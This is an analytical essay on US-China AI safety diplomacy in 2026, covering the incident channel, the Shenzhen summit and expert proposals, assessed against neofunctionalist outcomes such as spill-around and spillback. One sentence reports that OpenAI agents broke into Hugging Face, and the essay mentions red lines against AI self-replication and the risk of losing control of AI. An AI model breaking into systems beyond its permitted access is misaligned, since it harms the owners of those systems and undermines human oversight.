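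The Chinese account contains no such agreement. In a Xinhua report on Guangming Online, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not mention weapons, military decisions or a commitment by either side. It says Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", which is its only use of the American term.

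The two accounts are compatible. Xi may have said something in private about military decisions that his officials preferred to publish as a general principle, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific agreement. But the 2024 nuclear statement appeared in both governments' accounts, so it is better established than anything known about Shenzhen. Unless Beijing confirms the limit, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation.

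If the agreement is real, it extends the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to military force in general and covers a subject that the September texts left out. Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In the same interview he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

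The leaders also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Xinhua did not report whether the plan would include AI.

### Whether the November exchange took place

It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue held the exchange that both governments had announced for November. As of 17 November, they had still not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session.

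The two governments could count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, since both men raised AI. That would satisfy the wording in both texts, but the conversation lasted an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, which left no time to compare testing methods. Officials could also have met without announcing it. Preparations for the September talks became public only because five people spoke to Reuters anonymously.

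The Board of Trade, which the two leaders had discussed in Beijing in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it six days later. If AI officials had met before the Shenzhen summit, both governments would have had a similar reason to announce it. The lack of an announcement is therefore mild evidence that they had not met by then, though it does not cover the last ten days of the month.

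The status of the incident channel is just as uncertain. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as under construction. Since then, neither government is known to have announced that the channel works, named the offices at each end, or sent a warning through it. A government might keep a warning secret, but it would have little reason to hide the opening of a channel that both had already publicized.

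Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected them to settle the tariff reduction on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. No AI item for Miami has become public. The leaders could easily add one, as they may have done in Shenzhen, but the incident channel, unlike the truce, has no deadline.

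### Scientists and multilateral bodies

Other cooperation on AI safety takes place outside direct talks between the two governments. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley summit and reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, had an advisory panel of nominees from 30 countries, including the United States and China. The United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026. Chinese and Western scientists also meet privately in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval. The United Nations has its own scientific panel and held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July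 2026. The secretary-general, António Guterres, named safety as one of four priorities there, according to *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

China is also trying to build an institution of its own. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and he stressed giving poorer countries access to AI as much as controlling its risks. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most in the Global South, at the Shanghai AI conference a year later. The United States has preferred to promote exports of American AI to its allies. Brookings, a Washington research institute, titled its briefing on these meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). These bodies can give American and Chinese officials the common facts and terms that the incident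 channel badly needs, but they cannot require either government to do anything.

### How the steps score

The table uses the scale from 0 (no contact) to 5 (verified binding limits). For each step, it shows both the level demonstrably reached in practice and the level the step would reach if the governments did what they announced.

| Step | Subject | Announced | Operated by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
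| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Risks of the most capable models | 1 | 1, during the summit |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Risks and misuse of AI | 1 | 1, for one day |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | 1 | 1, between the leaders |
| AI Dialogue, September 2026 | Risks and benefits of AI | 1 | 1 in New York, later session unconfirmed |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Warnings of serious incidents | 2 | Unconfirmed |
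| Bessent's agenda, November 2026 | Testing and human oversight | 1 | Unconfirmed |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Humans in military decisions | 1 | 1, between the leaders |

The incident channel is the only step that would go beyond an exchange of views. Level 2 requires designated offices that can reach each other at any time. Bessent and He can presumably telephone each other already, which is arguably a channel, but it does not replace an office with technical staff on duty at night.

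Testing scores 1 because the officials would only describe their methods. It would score 3 if American and Chinese testers ran the same test, even on a harmless model, and compared the results.

The two statements on human control are harder to score. Level 4 requires each side to accept a limit and report on its own compliance, and in Lima the presidents only accepted a limit. The scale has no level for a limit that governments declare and never mention again. A score of 1 may be too low for the Lima statement, because a president who broke it would contradict something his own government had published. The Shenzhen agreement does not have even that protection on the Chinese side. If both governments published the same sentence about military decisions and described how their armed forces apply it, the score would rise to 4, even without inspectors.

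## Which outcome AI safety cooperation most resembles

Four outcomes in Schmitter's table could describe the talks between Washington and Beijing: encapsulation, spill-around, early spillover, and early spillback. Haas's later work suggests a fifth reading, in which AI is one item in a larger bargain and none of Schmitter's labels fits well. Some evidence supports each reading, partly because so little has happened yet.

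### Encapsulation

The argument for encapsulation has two premises:

1. The two governments took up a limited task, AI safety, and kept their dispute over chips out of it.
2. Since then, neither has moved the other. Washington tightened its chip controls on 16 November and the leaders still discussed AI three days later, while the talks have done nothing to soften the controls.

If both are true, the cooperation is confined to its task and insulated from the rivalry around it.

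Many specialists want this kind of narrow cooperation. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a regular exchange of technical information in which neither side gives anything up. They would keep export controls, restrictions on open-source models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. Each government would adopt a safety measure because it finds the measure useful, whatever the other does. They also cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tougher chip controls but thinks these need not rule out cooperation on safety.

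Sheehan's colleague Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, likewise rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, base their advice on precedent. They find that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when it meets regularly, stays narrow and benefits both sides. Their main model is the 1998 agreement behind the maritime safety meetings. Beijing cancelled those meetings in August 2022, so even a narrow, regular dialogue can stop for more than a year.

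This is good evidence of what advisers want but weaker evidence of what the governments have built. The events of November are also a poor test of insulation. The leaders had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss in Shenzhen, so Xi had reason to meet Trump even if he had lost interest in AI safety. The AI Dialogue may not have met since September, in which case there was no session for the chip controls to disrupt.

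The first premise also has a problem because the governments have not decided what the task is. Within six months, Bessent's stated aims grew from keeping models away from criminals to include incident alerts, testing and military decisions. By contrast, the two navies that signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement knew from the start which accidents they wanted to prevent.

Military decisions are also high politics, which an encapsulated technical arrangement would normally avoid. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) relays a CNN report that American forces nearly attacked a Chinese ship they believed was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. If AI can contribute to a mistake like that, a rule about human involvement bears directly on war and peace.

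This objection is only as strong as the understanding reached in Shenzhen. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that in 2024 each government would have kept humans in control of its nuclear weapons anyway, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so. If the Shenzhen understanding was similar, the leaders discussed high politics without conceding anything. The fact that the task changes is therefore the better argument against encapsulation.

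### Spill-around

Since May the two governments have gone from one subject to several, but neither has publicly accepted a duty on any of them. This is spill-around if the scope of their cooperation has grown and its level has not.

The claim about level is well supported. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Outside specialists do not expect binding rules either. At a Brookings event in October, James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, and he thought standards, principles and guidelines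 were more realistic. Sheehan, on the same panel, hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

Governments may also prefer talks that bind nobody, as Schmitter's Central American ministers seem to have done. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel draws on a career as an American diplomat to list reasons why both leaders might want to talk and do nothing. Talks give them another item for a summit document, make them look responsible, and let them put off binding rules.

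It is less certain that scope has grown. Incident alerts, pre-release testing and human oversight all concern the same models and have so far involved the same negotiators, so by Nye's measure, listing them separately may only divide the existing agenda into more items. A rule on military decisions would extend the scope because the armed forces would have to apply it, but neither defence ministry is known to have started work on one.

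A working incident channel would count against spill-around if it created a real obligation, but a telephone line alone does not create one. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Kimmel adds that during the 2023 balloon incident, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, and the Chinese side did not connect the call.

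Spill-around would no longer be the right description if the US and China agreed on a duty to warn, with a threshold and a deadline for reporting, and then kept to it. Each would have given up some freedom to hide its own failures. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), 玉渊谭天, a social media account run by Chinese state television, called for rules on which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what the consequences of not reporting should be. Neither government has officially proposed any such consequences.

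### Early spillover

The most hopeful reading treats the incident channel as the first link in a chain:

1. An exchange of views in New York led within a week to an agreement on an incident channel.
2. The channel cannot work well until both sides agree on what a serious incident is.
3. They cannot agree on that without comparing how they test models and what they find.
4. Governments that want the channel to work will therefore take up shared testing, and perhaps later shared rules.

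Neofunctionalists used the same reasoning to explain how cooperation on steel would lead to cooperation on railway rates. Godek and Elmgren do not use the theory, but their proposed dialogue has a similar structure. Participants would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterward, which would be difficult without the definitions.

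Chinese writers have made similar suggestions. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could develop into more formal crisis mechanisms. Xiao also sees room for agreement on testing methods and incident reporting. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), written for a Chinese audience in Caixin, Gilad Abiri points out that a notification system is useful only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the logical next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

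The technical basis for shared testing is better than it was in 2024. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his own company's. An incident in July 2026 also showed how the two countries depend on each other. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a Chinese open-source model helped contain the incident, according to Xiao.

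The fullest version of the argument comes from an American think tank close to the Democrats. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five results for the September talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a definition of the kind of security threat that would justify slowing AI development
- a working group on how to slow it, with a date for the first meeting
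- a joint pledge to publish research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents about the risk of losing that control

In September, the governments accepted the first suggestion, which required the least of them. They also named a month for another exchange, although neither said it would be about slowing down. They published no definition, no pledge on research and no joint statement.

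The missing definition matters most because the rest of the chain depends on it. Before the September talks, Chinese state television published a post asking Washington to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The broadcaster also raised the possibility of jointly testing seriously harmful capabilities, but wanted proof that any rules would apply equally to American companies. American officials could reasonably reply that the same capability can be both a security threat and a competitive advantage. For instance, a model that finds software flaws helps its owner both defend and attack networks.

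Secrecy limits the third step as well. Singer supports an exchange on testing, but would not let either side explain how it prompts a model to reveal sensitive data, or share the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into their models. Testers need some of this information to tell whether two results are comparable. Steel officials did not have this problem, because railways could publish their rates without making anyone less safe.

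Opponents of binding limits take the possibility of spillover seriously too. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, warned in *AI Dialogue with China*, published before the May summit, that productive dialogues "can drift into binding constraints". It gives two examples of what may follow. Japan left the naval limits of the 1922 Washington treaty system in 1934, after its rivals had planned their fleets around them, and the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after signing a treaty that banned them. R Street thinks cheating on an AI agreement would be even easier, because nobody can tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules. It therefore wants crisis channels and conversation, but no enforceable commitments.

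R Street's history supports its point about cheating better than its point about drift. The governments that signed those two treaties had set out to negotiate limits, rather than drifting into them from an exchange of views. Washington is also watching for drift. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". As the Center for American Progress notes, this is partly a prediction about China, so a serious Chinese offer would test it, but no such offer is public.

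### Experts, companies and leaders

Neofunctionalists expect experts, officials and interest groups to push governments toward deeper cooperation. Here the push seems to have come from the leaders themselves. Bessent said Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). At the October event, Kyle Chan of Brookings said official talks mattered because they showed a "green light from the top in China". If the leaders began the process for their own reasons, its early growth is not evidence of spillover, even if scope and level both rise.

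Experts were discussing these issues before the leaders reached an agreement, but that order does not show that the experts caused it. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast episode, features a participant in seven years of unofficial talks on AI and national security. Writing in Lawfare in June 2024, Christian Ruhl proposed a hotline for AI incidents, more than two years before the leaders agreed to set one up.

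China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li, gives reasons to doubt that the results of unofficial US–China talks on AI reach American policy. Brookings and Tsinghua have held twelve rounds of talks since October 2019, with money from private foundations, and produced a joint glossary of AI terms. Li considers the glossary more precise than anything the US government has written on the subject, but finds no procedure for bringing its definitions into official American standards. In Washington, the people who attend such talks have little contact with the people who brief Congress on AI. Li thinks Chinese researchers have more influence on their government, though their closeness to it makes Western colleagues less willing to trust joint work.

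The timing points to another cause. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April 2026 the turning point. Anthropic said that the model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. About five weeks later, the presidents agreed to hold talks. Most plausibly, experts had already suggested a hotline, fear of the model made it urgent, and the leaders made the decision. None of these was a side effect of earlier cooperation between the two governments.

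However, the objection shows only that September is not evidence of spillover. Spillover could still follow. Governments also began the Coal and Steel Community from above, at Monnet's urging, and Haas's theory applies only after that first step, when it predicts who will demand the next one.

The United States has some pressure from below. The Center for American Progress reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But this pressure is within one country, whereas Haas's firms and unions organised across borders. American and Chinese developers accuse each other of theft and bad faith. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In September he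 called for a safety slowdown in an essay that also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger.

Officials cannot yet push either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) found in June that neither government had an institution with both the technical capacity to evaluate models and authority over national security. Xiao describes the same gap, with the knowledge in companies and universities and the authority in government. AI safety cooperation has no equivalent of the High Authority's staff, who could propose a wider remit and knew enough about steel to defend it.

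### Spillback

Official talks on AI lapsed after one session in 2024, and the two countries have also cut other channels during repeated crises. The AI Dialogue depends on the same two governments, which still distrust each other, so on this reasoning it will lapse too.

Much of the evidence comes from Kimmel's history, which covers Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the Belgrade bombing and the 2001 collision between an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter. The bombing and the collision both led to major cuts in contact. An agreement can also fail while talks continue. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. In Kimmel's account, the agreement was short-lived, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The accusations about copied models raise much the same problem.

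There are many possible triggers. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) names the new chip controls, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as tests of the current détente. In September, Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. Washington then tightened its chip controls in the month set for the next exchange.

The Dialogue also resembles the channels that Beijing suspended in August 2022. Washington proposed the alert system and has set most of the public agenda, while Beijing, as Xiao admits, had not published clear objectives of its own. If Chinese leaders believe that the Americans value the talks more, suspending them is an easy way to penalize Washington. Beijing has another reason for caution. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat,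 who said that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI, including its failures and vulnerabilities.

If Beijing left, though, it would lose the chance to ask about Mythos and later American models. The Center for American Progress suggests the Communist Party probably worries more about an uncontrolled American model than about Chinese companies' models, because it thinks it can control those companies. That is a guess about the leadership's thinking, but it fits the questions Chinese officials were asking.

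The first talks may also have failed because the two sides sent people with different expertise, which planning can correct. Singer writes that the United States sent technical experts to Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted to talk about export controls. In 2026 both governments have put economic negotiators in charge, so the expertise is now similar, although R Street objects that the Treasury has "no business" setting technical norms for AI safety. If neither delegation includes people who test models, the talks could run out of substance even without a crisis.

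The main argument against calling the present situation spillback is that there is little to withdraw. Apart from the unconfirmed channel, the arrangement consists of exchanges of views. Spillback is quite likely at some point, but it would do limited damage until officials relied on the channel for warnings.

### One item in a larger bargain

Haas's idea of fragmented issue linkage suggests that the AI talks may have no separate course to classify. China Daily reported that Bessent and He discussed AI during trade consultations. The Washington summit also mixed the two subjects. ABC News reports that the leaders extended their tariff truce by two months, that China agreed to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and in 2028, and that Washington pressed for more rare earths. If the AI talks advance when this bargain goes well and stop when it does not, their scope and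 level mainly reflect the state of the bargain.

This argument is weak because a shared list does not show linkage in Haas's sense, which also requires the problems to affect one another. Coal purchases and AI incidents do not affect one another, so putting them in one document is closer to a package deal, or just a long agenda. Chips and AI safety are connected, but the negotiators left chips out of the talks.

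The analysts who want to keep AI safety separate from economic issues have not noticed how hard that may be. Kimmel would leave export controls in the economic channels, where officials already discuss them, and use the AI talks for safety. In 2026, however, Bessent and He run both. They can separate the agenda items, but when they discuss AI, each will remember what the other did on tariffs.

Schmitter's labels remain useful even if Haas's idea of issue linkage fits, because they classify what happened to an arrangement, while linkage concerns how governments decide. A trade bargain could produce spill-around in AI, and its collapse could produce spillback. If the issues are linked, anyone trying to predict the next AI meeting would need to follow trade in soybeans and rare earths as well as AI.

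### How much trust the talks need

Analysts disagree most about trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the incident channel "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. The Center for American Progress agrees and thinks self-interest is enough even for talks on slowing AI development. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consulting firm, expected substance "only after mutual trust is built", but he still considered the September meeting a success because it kept the dialogue going.

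Sun and Chen can both be right, because they are talking about different levels of cooperation. A government can answer a phone call without trusting the caller. It needs more confidence to believe that a damaging intrusion was an accident and hold back its response, and still more to let a rival's engineers take part in a test. Sun's argument is convincing for setting up a channel and sending the first message, but Chen's applies once someone has to act on that message.

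Chinese institutions have generally been optimistic in public. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for AI cooperation as promising. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September results as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than a friendship between two leaders. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thought an alert system would be easy to achieve but doubted whether the governments would use it well, and noted that companies had no part in it. He expected that "little will change" in the competition between the two countries.

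Harjani's forecast has held so far, and the narrowing gap between the two countries' models may make it hold for longer. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Li expects convergence to help cooperation because countries with similar models face similar accidents. But convergence also gives each side more reason to fear that a small concession will determine who leads.

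Before the September summit, Kimmel tried to measure such expectations by polling seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. They rated cooperation on twelve possible subjects from 1 to 5 for value and feasibility. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. But the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every subject.

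Thirteen people, most of them from one diplomat's contacts, cannot settle the matter, and the officials may be judging new talks by old disappointments. But their experience is relevant because people who have negotiated with China know how often a promising subject is dropped after the first meeting, as happened with the AI talks in 2024.

### Whether ten weeks can support a label

Only ten weeks passed between the September announcements and 5 December. Which label fits also depends heavily on where the comparison begins, even if one counts only the governments' known actions.

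| Compared with | Change by 5 December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, after Geneva and Lima | Perhaps one new subject, military decisions in general; highest level still 1 | Encapsulation or spill-around |
| April 2026, before the talks were agreed | Scope and level both up from zero | Spillover |
| 26 September 2026, after the Washington summit | Perhaps one new subject; highest level still 1 | Encapsulation or spill-around |

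The spillover in the second row means very little, because any arrangement that starts from nothing gains scope and level at its first meeting. The other two rows depend on whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described in Shenzhen. If he did, scope has grown slightly, but if not, almost nothing has changed since late 2024 except that the two governments stopped talking and then resumed.

Schmitter also warns that his model predicts poorly for young arrangements. The AI Dialogue is one, and it has not clearly been through a crisis. November's chip controls came close, but neither government treated them as a reason to break off contact.

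Spill-around best describes what the governments have announced. They have raised several subjects without binding themselves on any of them, and this reading, unlike the others, does not depend on a crisis, test or lapse that has yet to occur. The fit is loose, since some of the subjects overlap and one is known only from a single official's account. The label is not a forecast, because a working channel with a duty to warn would make spillover the better comparison, and a cancelled session could make it spillback.

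### Signs to look for

Each reading implies events that outsiders could observe, at least in part.

| Reading | Signs in its favour | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | The channel keeps working through a crisis over Taiwan or export controls and deals only with AI incidents | Officials keep adding subjects, or use alerts to bargain over chips |
| Spill-around | New working groups meet, but neither government does anything it would not have done anyway | A government sends an embarrassing warning because it had agreed to |
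| Early spillover | The two sides agree on alert thresholds, then run joint tests, then accept a limit on capabilities | After several sessions, officials still only describe their testing methods |
| Spillback | Sessions stop, a call goes unanswered, or one side suspends the talks as a penalty | Talks resume on schedule after a serious quarrel |
| Issue linkage | The AI talks start and stop with the trade negotiations, or Washington trades chips for safety measures | The trade truce ends and the AI talks continue |

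Agreed thresholds are the most likely of the stronger signs to appear, and Chinese and American specialists both ask for them. Observers should check whether the two governments publish the same text. Two different lists of reportable incidents would repeat the problem from September, when each side announced its own version of the Dialogue.

The first real notification would reveal more than any communiqué, though the public might not learn of it for years. A sender gives up little by warning of an incident that the other side has already discovered. But a warning about a hidden failure in the sender's own leading model would show that the channel had changed someone's behaviour, especially if the recipient then held back from retaliating.

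Joint tests would be a larger step than the panellists at the October event expected from the next round. Sheehan hoped for a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents, and Chan thought both were feasible. Achieving both would be consistent with every reading except spillback.

A limit on capabilities would be the clearest evidence of spillover, but it is the least likely sign to appear soon, given Trump's opposition to regulation. If both governments slowed their developers in the same month because each feared its own models, that would be Sheehan's parallel action, though outsiders could mistake it for spillover. The limit would count as a gain in authority only if one government kept to it when it would have preferred to go faster.

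The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so unlike a crisis over Taiwan, it provides a test of encapsulation with a known date. If the leaders fail to renew it and the AI officials meet anyway, the case for encapsulation will become much stronger and the case for issue linkage much weaker. If they do renew it, the AI talks will probably continue too, and observers will still not know whether the talks can survive without the truce.
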